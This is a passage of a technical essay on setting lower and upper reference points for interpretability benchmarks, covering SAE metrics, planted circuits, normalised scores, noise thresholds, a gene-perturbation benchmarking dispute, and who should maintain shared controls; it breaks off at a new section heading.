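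A supervised method can also score lower than the methods it is meant to bound. Mueller and colleagues looked for the variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, and scored each method by how often swapping that variable changed the answer as predicted. In Gemma-2-2B, the supervised method that did best overall reached 35% at its best layer, while a learned selection of SAE features reached 44%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the supervised method scored higher, 65% to 55%. These results show that a supervised score is a strong comparison but not a true upper limit. They don't show that a method without labels can do better, because the selection of SAE features also used supervision.

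On artificial data, a supervised upper bound can show how much of a shortfall is avoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974 at detecting when a feature fires, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. The SAE fell about 0.12 short of a perfect score, and about a fifth of that gap (0.026) remained even with labelled probes. The comparison is approximate because the SAE's score averages over latents, and several latents may match the same feature.

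The probes fall short of 1 because features overlap. Activations in this testbed have an average length of 28, and the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036. The other features therefore add noise of about 28 × 0.036, or 1.0, to the reading of a feature whose typical strength is 4 or 5. Training the probes reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The same probes had an accuracy of 0.9998, because most features are absent from most samples. The ceiling and the method therefore have to be scored with the same metric.

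### Agreement between repeat measurements

Some answer keys are noisy, for example when people or language models supply the labels. Even a perfect method will disagree with such a key wherever the key is wrong. Repeating the measurements shows how large this effect is, and some benchmarks in cell biology use the agreement between repeats as a ceiling.

The agreement between duplicates is actually a little too low to be a strict upper limit. Suppose each measurement is the truth plus independent noise of the same size, and two measurements have a correlation of r. A method that returned the truth would have a correlation of

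√r

with either measurement, because only one side of that comparison is noisy. If the duplicates correlate at 0.64, a perfect method would reach 0.80. A method that scores 0.70 has beaten the duplicates but still has room to improve.

Planted answers usually have no such noise, but the metrics often do. If a metric's scores for a set of SAEs correlate at 0.64 with its own scores on a second run, their expected correlation with true quality is at most 0.80. Some SAE metrics are too noisy for small differences in score to be meaningful. For one Gemma-2-2B SAE, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) had a mean score of 0.025 at its standard setting, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across five seeds. By Chanin's formula, two single-run scores must differ by 3.93 standard deviations to be reliably different. Here that is 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

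Variation between training runs also limits agreement. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is trained again from a different seed. A match close to 100% is therefore unlikely when one trained SAE is used as the answer key for another.

### Planted circuits that have rivals

For a planted circuit, the oracle is a ranking that puts every planted edge above all the others. Its AUROC is 1 because the score measures agreement with the builders' list of planted edges. But the network may contain other circuits that reproduce its behaviour equally well, and a method that finds one of them will score below 1.

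In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how common such rivals can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

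Larger models have the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits contained different edges, even across repeated extractions with words of similar frequency. But the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The same procedure did find a real difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

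None of these networks had a planted circuit, and planting can remove many of the rivals. The penalty in Gupta and colleagues' training method makes it hard for a component outside the circuit to do part of the task. But such a component may still add a constant amount to every output, and it may behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. A method that sets components to zero, instead of swapping their activations between inputs as the training does, could therefore correctly find that an outside component has an important effect. The penalty also applies to whole components, so it does not directly stop two planted components from communicating over an edge missing from the builders' list.

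The best edge ranking in Mueller and colleagues' test had an AUROC of 0.81, and the missing 0.19 could come from the method's mistakes or from a rival circuit. To tell these apart, a researcher can run the circuit that the method found and measure its faithfulness,

(circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score).

Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the model with every component switched off, and 1 if it matches the full model. A circuit with poor edge recovery and a faithfulness near 1 is evidence of a rival circuit. The planted circuit should go through the same test to show what score a correct answer gets. Mueller and colleagues average the distance from perfect faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and even a perfect ranking may score imperfectly at sizes too small to hold the whole planted circuit.

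The test must keep only the edges that the method selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, and Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An increase that large could easily bring a wrong circuit up to the upper reference point.

### Whether a ceiling has to be reachable

The main objection to oracles is that they can make every method look poor. The best average cosine in Chanin's set of trained SAEs was 0.79, against the oracle's 1. Those SAEs had too few latents for the data, and their training rewarded mixing features, so some of the 0.21 gap may be unavoidable for any SAE trained that way. A reader might still blame the designers for the whole gap.

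Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this gap is the problem they want researchers to solve. SAEs for language models will also be too small, so a better design should recover features cleanly even when the SAE is too small. Lowering the ceiling to what current designs can reach would hide the problem. The objection also does not apply to using an oracle to test a metric. SCR should have ranked the true features first whether or not anyone could train an SAE to find them.

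Authors can avoid the dispute by reporting two ceilings. For detecting features in SynthSAEBench, they would report the SAE's F1 of 0.88 beside 0.974 for the labelled probes and 1 for the oracle. Comparing the SAE with the probes shows how far it is from a result already achieved, and comparing it with the oracle shows how far it is from a complete answer. For circuits, the natural pair is an AUROC of 1 for edge recovery and the planted circuit's own faithfulness.

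The lower of the two ceilings needs a date and a description of how it was obtained, because a better probe or encoder could raise it. A method may also beat it, as the SAE features did on two-digit addition in Gemma-2-2B. The oracle's score changes only if the testbed or the metric changes.

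## How to report a score relative to lower and upper reference points

Authors who have measured a floor and a ceiling can report a score as the share of the distance between them that the method covers:

normalised score = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method gets 0 if it matches the floor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences then change sign. Some methods will score below 0 or above 1, and authors should report those values unchanged, since a score above 1 is a sign that the ceiling was set too low or that the metric is faulty.

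### Skill scores and chance-adjusted scores

Weather forecasters use the same formula and call the result a skill score. Their floor is a forecast that needs no meteorology, such as the long-term average for the date or a repeat of today's weather. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, so the formula becomes

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the floor).

If predicting the long-term average gives a mean squared error of 10 and the forecast gives 6, the forecast's skill is 0.4. R², which measures how well the geography probes did, is a skill score whose lower reference point is always predicting the average.

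Bauer and colleagues report a chance-adjusted score for AObench, their suite of eleven tests for activation oracles. Such adjustments usually take the score expected from guessing as the lower reference point and 1 as the upper. An AUROC of 0.83 would become (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.66, and an accuracy of 0.50 on yes-or-no questions would become 0. On the whole suite, the original training recipe scored 0.244 and the improved one scored 0.435.

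However, guessing is a low baseline for an activation oracle. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and were too unsure of it to present it as strong evidence. If the result is right, the oracle would score close to 0 with the text-only model as the lower reference point, and most of the 0.435 would reflect what a model can learn by reading the text.

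### One SAE measured from two floors

Chanin's audit compared real and damaged SAEs. On sae-probes, the real SAE scored 0.881 and the random SAE with matched sparsity scored 0.745. If guessing scores 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, the real SAE covers 0.381 / 0.5 = 0.76 of the range above guessing, but only 0.136 / 0.255 = 0.53 of the range above the random SAE. On automated interpretation, the real SAE scored 0.790 and the random one 0.694, so with the same guessing score and ceiling, the real SAE covers 0.58 of the range above guessing and 0.31 of the range above the random SAE.

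Both reference points involve assumptions. Nobody has shown that an SAE could score 1 on either metric. If the best possible score on sae-probes were 0.95, the share of the possible improvement over the random SAE would rise from 0.53 to 0.66. For automated interpretation, the guessing score of 0.5 is also uncertain, because a model that always answers "no" will score above 0.5 if most of the test texts do not activate the latent.

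Readers can change the floor themselves if they know where the new floor lies on the old scale. Suppose a method has a normalised score of N above guessing and the random SAE has one of r. The method's score above the random SAE is then

(N − r) / (1 − r).

On sae-probes, r is 0.49, and (0.76 − 0.49) / 0.51 gives 0.53 again.

Normalising a score cannot fix a metric that ignores the decoder. The sae-probes metric ignores it, so an SAE with a shuffled decoder scores 0.53, the same as the real SAE.

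### How the ratio can mislead

Noise in the normalised score grows as the range between floor and ceiling narrows. If a method's raw score varies by 0.01 between runs, its normalised score varies by about 0.04 on sae-probes, where the ceiling is 0.255 above the random SAE floor. With a floor of 0.90 and a ceiling of 0.95, the normalised score would vary by 0.20.

Normalising can also reverse a ranking. The SAEs that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained on board-game models had a coverage score of 0.52 for Othello and 0.48 for chess. With the random network as the floor and the linear probe as the ceiling, the normalised scores are (0.52 − 0.27) / (0.99 − 0.27) = 0.35 for Othello and (0.48 − 0.11) / (0.98 − 0.11) = 0.43 for chess. The normalised comparison is fairer because indiscriminate latents score higher in Othello, but it depends on the random network being the right floor for both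 games.

Normalising cannot change the order of the methods on a single task where they share a floor and ceiling. It can change their order when scores are averaged over tasks, because it gives more weight to tasks with a small gap between floor and ceiling. The table shows two invented methods on two tasks, each with a ceiling of 1. The first task has a floor of 0.50, and the second has a floor of either 0.80 or 0.90.

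| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, first task | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Raw score, second task | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Average normalised score, second floor at 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average normalised score, second floor at 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Raising the floor alone changes the winner from method A to method B, so an author who chooses the floor after seeing the results can choose which method wins. The choice of floor can also change the winner on a single task if each SAE has its own random control, matched to its design and sparsity.

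An average can also hide a failure on one test. AObench's hallucination score, where higher is better, combines four tests, including whether the oracle notices missing information and whether it can predict a hidden number. The improved oracle scored 84.6%. If each test is scored from 0 to 100%, three perfect results and one of about 38% would give the same score.

Finally, two metrics can share both end points and still disagree about everything between them. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes, tests its metrics by scoring mixtures of a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the average response over all the genes tested, and the ceiling comes from a separate set of measurements of the same response. The benchmark reports

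100 × [S(a) − S(0)] / [S(1) − S(0)],

where S(a) is the score of a mixture with a share a of the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is exactly right and a is one half. The mixture is then half as far from the truth as the floor is. Its squared error is a quarter of the floor's, so mean squared error gives it 75. The square root of that error gives it 50. A normalised score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that a method has found three quarters of the answer, and normalised scores from different metrics are not on a common scale.

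People who build interpretability testbeds could run the same test by replacing a known share of an oracle's directions with random ones. The score from a sound metric should fall steadily as that share grows.

### The smallest difference between two runs that means anything

Chanin gives a rule for deciding whether two SAEs really differ when each has been scored once. Let s be the standard deviation of the metric when the same SAE is scored repeatedly with different random seeds. The difference between two independent scores varies by √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the rule uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% limit is 2.78, where a normal curve would give 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

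2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

On sae-probes with five latents, s was 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008 before rounding, so a lead of 0.005 would not show that one SAE is better. SCR with 500 latents deleted is much noisier. Its s was 0.022, so two SAEs have to differ by almost 0.09 to show that one is better.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, the threshold is t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3 × s for three runs and 1.5 × s for five. Chanin's text gives 1.6 × s and 1.0 × s, which leave out the √2 in the formula. Authors should estimate s on their own SAE, because s differed by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs Chanin tested.

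For normalised scores, the threshold is the raw threshold divided by the distance between floor and ceiling. On sae-probes, a raw threshold of 0.008 becomes about 0.03 when the random SAE is the floor.

The rule covers noise in the scoring but not in the training. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and compared them on 34 scores. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance on only seven of those scores. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant came first with each of the three training seeds. A claim about a design, rather than about one trained SAE, needs repeated training runs.

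### Uncertainty in the floor

The floor is a measurement too, and its noise carries over into the ratio. If the errors in the three measurements are independent and small compared with the range, the standard deviation of a normalised score N is approximately

√(σₘ² + (1 − N)²σ_f² + N²σ_c²) / (ceiling − floor),

where σₘ, σ_f and σ_c are the standard deviations for the method, the floor and the ceiling. The floor's noise matters most when the method scores close to the floor, and the ceiling's noise matters most near the ceiling.

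For automated interpretation, Chanin reports standard deviations of 0.010 for the real SAE and 0.012 for the random one. With a fixed ceiling of 1, the normalised score is 0.31 ± 0.04, or ± 0.03 if the floor's noise is ignored. For sae-probes, the normalised score is 0.53 ± 0.01. These figures are rough because each comes from three runs. They also come from scoring the same random SAE repeatedly, and a new set of random weights might score differently. A testbed should draw several random SAEs and include the variation between them in σ_f.

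The formula fails when the range is so narrow that noise could reduce it to zero. It also ignores that a method and its floor are often scored on the same test questions, so a hard set lowers both scores. Researchers can account for the shared questions by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recompute the whole ratio, and do this many times. The middle 95% of these ratios is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

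### When an average prediction beat deep learning

A dispute in biology shows what can go wrong when a metric doesn't separate the lower reference point from the upper one. Biologists can switch a gene off or make it more active, which they call a perturbation, and measure how thousands of other genes in the cell respond. There are far too many possible combinations of perturbations to test, so several groups have trained deep-learning models to predict the results.

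Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple baselines. For pairs of genes, the baseline added the measured effects of the two single perturbations, and every deep model had a substantially larger error. For single genes whose perturbations were not in the training data, one baseline always predicted the average of the training data, and none of the deep models tested consistently beat it. For these single genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues divided each model's error by the error of this baseline and bootstrapped the ratio, which can be subtracted from one to give a skill score.

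*Systema*, an evaluation framework by another group, likewise found that simple averages performed about as well as existing methods on ten datasets.

In simulations and in real data, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (*Diversity by Design*, 2025) found two reasons why a prediction that ignores the perturbed gene scores so well.

One cause is that perturbed cells tend to differ from the untreated control cells in the same ways. A popular metric correlates the predicted change in each gene, relative to the controls, with the real change. Suppose the shared change has a variance of 4 across genes and the change specific to one perturbation has a variance of 1. The average prediction captures only the shared change, but its correlation with the real changes is √(4/5), or 0.89. Both groups therefore recommend measuring changes from the average of all perturbed cells. Scores fell substantially when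 the Brbic Lab, which developed Systema, made this switch.

The other cause is that most perturbations strongly affect only a few genes. Suppose ten of 1,000 genes change by 1 unit and measurement noise has a variance of 0.05. An uninformed prediction that misses all ten changes has a mean squared error of 0.05 + 10/1,000 = 0.06, and a perfect prediction has an error of 0.05. A model that predicts all ten changes correctly but adds random errors with a variance of 0.02 to every gene has an error of 0.07. On a scale where the uninformed prediction scores 0 and the perfect prediction scores 1, the model scores −1. If only the ten affected genes count, the three errors are 1.05, 0.05 and 0.07, and the model scores 0.98.

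Even a repeat of the experiment would fail on the first metric, with a normalised score of −4, because its own measurement noise brings its error to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If we counted only the affected genes, it would score 0.95.

### Testing the metric with positive and negative controls

Mejia and colleagues proposed using such a repeat as the ceiling. They randomly split the cells that received a perturbation in half and use one half to predict the other. They also proposed a weighted squared error that keeps every gene but gives more weight to genes that distinguish a perturbation from the others.

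*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) extended this to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. Its negative controls are predictions that contain no information about the particular perturbation. Its positive controls include the interpolated duplicate, a new version of the repeat experiment. The paper uses both kinds of control to judge how well calibrated a metric is, and summarises the result as the dynamic range fraction. If a metric gives a good prediction and an uninformative one the same or nearly the same score, it cannot rank the models that fall between them.

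Mean squared error and the correlation of changes from control cells often did badly on this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics did consistently well. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the average, the untreated controls and the linear models, and sometimes also beat the sum of single effects at predicting the effects of pairs. Miller and colleagues concluded that the earlier negative results were largely due to the metrics.

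### The critics' answer and later evidence

In their lecture slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) replied that every metric has drawbacks. They objected that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples. In the 1,000-gene example, a model could predict the ten real changes correctly and also predict changes of 1 unit in 100 genes that did not change. It would get a perfect score on the ten affected genes, but its error over all genes would be 0.15, far worse than the uninformed prediction's 0.06.

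Mejia and colleagues had made the same objection to discarding genes, so they use weights. False alarms still count for little under their weighting. Each gene's weight is its test statistic, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and then squared, so a gene at 0.1 counts for a hundredth as much as the most affected gene.

In the original study, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated their comparison for gene pairs using only the most affected genes and got the same overall result, which also weakens the claim that the metric explains everything.

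In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla accepts that the new metrics are better at exposing models that always predict the average, but objects to taking the reference from the data. If the reference includes the test perturbations, information about the answers leaks into the metric. If it includes only the training perturbations, scores depend on the data split, so results from different splits can't be compared. An interpretability testbed would have the same problem if it computed its floor from whichever models were in its test set.

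A simple model can also fairly score better than a complex one for a statistical reason. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a benchmark in *Genome Biology*, considers an effect of size β that a model must estimate from n samples with noise of standard deviation σ. Predicting no effect gives a lower squared error than estimating the real one whenever β is smaller than σ/√n. With σ = 1 and 25 samples, that covers every effect below 0.2. Predicting the average may then give the best available score on that metric, even though it gives no information about what the gene does.

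Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Shift Bioscience (2025), a company that uses such models to look for drug targets, announced the study of calibrated metrics as its own research, and the critics were defending their own published result.

Later work has not settled the question. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines*, from April 2026, also weighted or filtered genes and calibrated each metric against measured reference points. It found that deep models often still failed to beat simple linear ones by a meaningful margin on seven datasets. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues write in a review from the same month, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, that the question is still open and that metrics should suit the intended use.

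*Where Simple Baselines Fail* suggests that both sides may be partly right. For each perturbation, it measures how much of the range between the controls a simple baseline covers. The baseline nearly solved the problem in about 40% of cases and made little progress in about 30%. Deep models did better specifically on the second group, where they identified which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Averaging over all perturbations hid this improvement because easy cases dominate most test sets.

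Builders of interpretability testbeds should check a metric before using it to rank methods. If the ceiling doesn't score clearly above the floor, a normalised score is meaningless. SCR fails a similar check, since 11 trained SAEs outscored the oracle and would have normalised scores above 1. Builders should also choose the metric before they see how any new method scores on it. Otherwise they could keep trying metrics until one favours the method they prefer, and then call it well calibrated.

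### Raw scores, ratios, verdicts and p-values

The most useful format is to report raw scores beside every reference point, because readers can calculate any other format from them. A reader who disagrees with the choice of lower reference point can substitute another. But a table with five reference points for each of six metrics is hard to read.

A single normalised number is easy to compare and fits in an abstract. But with a ceiling of 1, a normalised score of 0.53 could come from a raw score of 0.881 and a floor of 0.745, or from a raw score of 0.953 and a floor of 0.90. The second result is far more sensitive to noise. Authors who use the ratio should name the floor and the ceiling in the same sentence.

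Pass-or-fail verdicts discard the most information. In Chanin's summary, all six metrics pass the test of distinguishing the random SAE from the real one, although the gap was large on RAVEL and not much bigger than the noise on TPP. Passing a test, such as ranking the oracle first, is still useful as a requirement for publishing a metric, provided that the scores appear next to the verdict.

A p-value from randomised models indicates whether the method's lead over the floor could be luck. It is a poor measure of the lead's size, since even a lead of 0.001 becomes significant with enough runs, so it should accompany the scores as a check rather than replace them.

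### A model results table

The table below presents three of Chanin's metrics in a format that other testbeds could copy. The scores are means and standard deviations over three runs. The normalised score uses the higher of the two floors.

| | sae-probes | Automated interpretation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (for RAVEL, making no edit) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random SAE, same sparsity | 0.745 ± 0.003 | 0.694 ± 0.012 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
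| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.290 ± 0.002 |
| **Real SAE** | **0.881 ± 0.000** | **0.790 ± 0.010** | **0.697 ± 0.004** |
| Ceiling (assumed, not measured) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised score above the higher floor | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |
| Smallest reliable difference, single runs | under 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The RAVEL column shows why the table needs more than one floor. The random SAE scored lower than making no edit, so using the random SAE as the floor would raise the normalised score from 0.39 to 0.57.

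The last row uses a multiplier of 6.1 instead of 3.93 because three runs give a less certain estimate of the noise than five. On automated interpretation, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.06 to reach the threshold, which is almost two thirds of the real SAE's lead over the random one. The threshold is this high partly because Chanin scored only 200 latents here. It was 0.016 with 1,000 latents and five runs on a larger SAE for the same model.

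In a testbed with planted features, the oracle's measured score would replace the assumed ceiling. A caption should state how many random SAEs were drawn, how many times the SAE under test was trained, and whether the floor was fixed before that SAE's score was known.

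## Who should build, run and update the controls

Someone has to build each control, run it on new methods and repair it when the software around it changes. The candidates are the developers of new methods, the makers of the testbed, the organisers of a shared task or leaderboard, and an outside body such as a conference track or public institute. None of them is well placed to do all three jobs. Developers have a stake in the result, testbed makers and organisers mostly work on temporary grants, and outside bodies tend to check a result only once.

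### What the organisers ran in the BlackboxNLP shared task

Mueller and colleagues launched MIB with two public leaderboards, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model stores a variable. BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used both for a competition in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The competition was a small part of the workshop, which accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and 3 shared-task papers (BlackboxNLP proceedings, 2025).

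In BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), teams in the circuit track uploaded either importance scores or nine ready-made circuits whose size limits ranged from 0.1% to 50% of the network. Teams could submit twice a week and did not have to cover every model and task. The organisers scored the entries on private test questions. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, those questions used names and objects that did not appear in the public data.

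The organisers also published scores for standard methods from MIB. They included random circuits for one of their two circuit metrics, the average distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the ordinary language models. On the name task, an entry that scores whole paths through the network got 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for the small model Qwen-2.5. Readers needed the random circuits' scores to see that the entry covered 97% of the range from random to perfect on GPT-2 but only 21% on Qwen.

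The other metric is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. Its table has no row for random circuits, but one can estimate their scores. If a circuit's faithfulness stays between 0 and 1 at every size, the area under the curve and the distance from 1 add up to 1, as they do for three standard methods on the hardest task. Random circuits should therefore score between 0.25 and 0.32. One of the standard methods, which ranks whole components instead of connections, scored between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven combinations of task and model, each time within 0.03 of the estimate for random circuits. These look like ordinary low scores in the table, but the method probably did no better than chance.

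No entrant has a score for MIB's model with a planted circuit, the only model in the circuit track with a known answer. Two of the three teams covered only three of the eleven other combinations of model and task, and Arad and colleagues suggest that memory, running time and access to processors may explain the gaps. Organisers who want results on a planted model should require them in every entry, since MIB's is among the smallest models to run.

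### Controls that organisers cannot run on uploaded results

The controls that organisers can run depend on what entrants submit. If an entrant submits only a list of importance scores, the organisers can compare the ranking with a random one, but they cannot run the method on an untrained network because they have only its output.

This mattered in the other track, where one team entered two methods that use non-linear functions to map activations into new coordinates. On facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B, both beat the strongest standard method by 8 to 12 points. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible map might find variables the model does not use, the problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated with random networks. Arad and colleagues call for more controls but do not say who should run them.

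The natural control is to train the same map on a network with random weights. Entrants had to upload the trained map, its inverse, the positions where it applies and code to load it. They did not have to upload the training code, so the organisers could not repeat the training on another network. Future rules could require a program that takes any model and returns a result. The organisers could then run it on a planted model, an untrained network and a model with a different plant. This would take more computing time, and the organisers would have to limit how long each program may run.

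### Upkeep of SAEBench and MIB

SAEBench's makers added sae-probes, the metric Chanin recommends most highly, after publication. They also publish result files for individual SAEs, so other people can check whether their own installation gives the same scores.

Chanin made this check for one Gemma-2-2B SAE. Eight of nine scores were within about 0.012 of the published ones, and the ninth, for SCR with 500 latents deleted, was 0.042 lower. To decide whether such a gap is only noise, compare it with

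t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of new runs, s is their standard deviation and t has n − 1 degrees of freedom. This assumes that the published score came from one run. With five new runs, the limit is about 3.0 × s. For SCR it is 0.11, so a gap of 0.042 is unremarkable. For automated interpretation the limit is only 0.009 and the gap was 0.008, which is close enough to justify checking whether the language model that judges the descriptions has changed.

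The code for RAVEL, which was not among the nine scores, had broken. It expected each layer of Gemma to return its activations in a tuple, a list-like container. In version 5.6.2 of transformers, the library that runs the language model, the layer returned them directly, and every RAVEL run failed until Chanin patched the code. An error like this is easy to notice because it stops the program, but a library change that only altered the scores could go undetected for months.

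RAVEL's entities and prompts in SAEBench also work only with Gemma-2-2B, so Chanin had to leave RAVEL out for the SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. People who study other models lose one of the suite's best checks on decoder directions.

MIB needed similar work. In August 2025, the code log for the mib-bench leaderboard listed 108 changes by five contributors. The latest included fixes for submissions on one of the science-question tasks and for inconsistent variable names. Such repairs rarely lead to a paper, so they are hard to fund and easily postponed.

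### The cost of one shared run

Training the three partly random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues with three seeds each (nine SAEs) takes 108 hours on an A100 processor. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this costs $216 for one SAE design at one sparsity level on one layer. Scoring all nine SAEs on five of the SAEBench metrics would add at most about 27 hours on a faster H100.

If ten teams study the same setting and each trains its own baselines, they use 1,080 hours to produce nearly the same nine SAEs ten times. One shared run would save 972 of those hours and remove accidental differences between the teams' baselines.

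A shared run has to cover the settings that people use, however. Korznikov and colleagues tested five sparsity levels on three layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B. Training all the baselines for two designs across these settings would take

2 × 5 × 3 × 108 = 3,240 hours,

or about $6,500 at the same price. A team that tests one design at five sparsity levels on one layer needs 540 hours for its own baselines, so the shared run costs as much as six such teams. It saves computing time from the seventh team on, provided that they all choose settings it covers.

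A shared set of baselines cannot cover a design that nobody has invented yet. A frozen decoder for a new kind of SAE has to use the new training rule, so the SAE's inventor has to train it. Sharing baselines also spreads mistakes. If a central group had published the frozen decoder that did no better than guessing on Llama-3-8B as the standard baseline, every new method would have beaten it. Whoever runs the shared baselines should publish the scores and trained weights so that others can spot such a failure.

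Random SAEs with matched sparsity are much easier to supply. Chanin used 20,000 tokens of text to set the single threshold in one of these SAEs. Each trained SAE needs its own random SAE because the sparsity has to match, but a leaderboard could build one automatically for every submission.

A full outside audit takes the most compute of the options. The experiments in Chanin's audit took roughly 700 to 850 H100 hours, and the whole project used two to three times as much. An audit that large makes sense when a suite first appears or changes substantially, but not for every new SAE.

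### How protein and weather researchers divide the work

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a recurring competition to predict what proteins do. Its organisers publish protein sequences, collect predictions by a deadline, and wait months for laboratories to report new experimental findings about some of those proteins. The answers are not yet in the databases when teams submit, so the organisers cannot leak them.

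The organisers run two baselines themselves. The naive baseline ignores the sequence and gives every protein the same predictions, scoring each function by how common it is among proteins already studied. The other uses BLAST, a standard search tool, to find similar sequences and copies their known functions. The first corresponds to an input-only predictor that uses only overall statistics, and the second to a low-compute method that a biologist might really use. The organisers used both baselines in the first round, in 2010 and 2011, and kept them in later rounds. They also ran them on older and newer databases to separate improvements in the methods from the effect of having more data. In 2023 the competition moved to Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests.

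The World Meteorological Organization relies on permanent institutions instead. Forecasting centres calculate their own scores by a common procedure, which fixes the grid, the regions, the formulas and the long-term averages used as a reference. Every month they send the results to a lead centre, which publishes them together. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is the lead centre for ordinary global forecasts, and the Japan Meteorological Agency is the lead centre for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Centres have exchanged scores under common rules for decades.

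The weather centres and CAFA both get fresh test data from work that others already do. Interpretability has no such supply, so somebody must keep planting new answers in models. The weather centres also have operating budgets, whereas grants and fellowships paid for most of the work on MIB and its shared task. Korznikov and colleagues had no dedicated funding beyond what their institutions provided. CAFA's arrangement is easier to copy because it needs only a group of organisers who return every few years with the same two baselines. The weather centres' arrangement would suit a public institute that already tests AI systems and could assign staff to the job permanently.

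### When a testbed changes

Mueller and colleagues intend MIB to be a living benchmark, so its contents will change. Each change can move the lower and upper reference points, even if the metric's name stays the same.

In Chanin's artificial data, for example, one control task probes for single features that the SAEs should not have learned. The correlation between the task's scores and true decoder quality was 0.23 in the original data. Chanin found that the correlation rose to 0.73 when all features fired 1.5 times as often, because a probe could then detect the features through other latents that fire at the same time. The panel for the new data had only nine SAEs, but the change is large, and the task no longer worked as a control.

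Minor changes to settings can also affect a metric's accuracy. When Chanin raised the batch size for training SCR's internal probe from 16 to 64, SCR's correlation with true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.54. A maintainer might make such a change only to speed up the code.

A version number should cover the models, the data, the metric's code and default settings, the software libraries, and any language model that acts as a judge. When one of these changes, the maintainers should rerun every reference point and a few earlier methods on both the old and new versions. Readers can then tell whether a score rose because the method improved or because the benchmark changed. The maintainers should also store the judge's answers along with the final scores, because nobody can run the old version if a company withdraws the judge.

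### Hidden questions and hidden models

MIB's models are public, but the questions in its private test set are hidden. Hiding them protects against methods that have memorised particular inputs, but protects less against people who keep submitting variants until one scores well by chance.

The shared task was open for about 11 weeks, long enough for 22 submissions at two a week. One of its tasks has only 50 private questions. A method that answers 80% of them as intended has a standard error of

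√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057.

Organisers should limit each team to a few attempts on the final test and report how many it used, because the best of many scores tends to be too high. If the errors of 22 equally good variants were independent, the best would score about 1.9 standard errors, or 11 percentage points, too high. Variants of one method make many of the same errors, so the real excess would be smaller.

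The makers of a planted testbed can hide the models too. They can train new networks with new circuits or rules, keep the answers private and run each entrant's program on those networks. They can also mix in unlabelled models with a different planted circuit or rule, and grade the program's reports on them against the one it was supposed to find. Every entrant would then be tested on the control automatically, and nobody could tune a method to do badly on it. After each round, the organisers should release the hidden models and make new ones, because old answers spread.

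### When testbed makers enter their own methods

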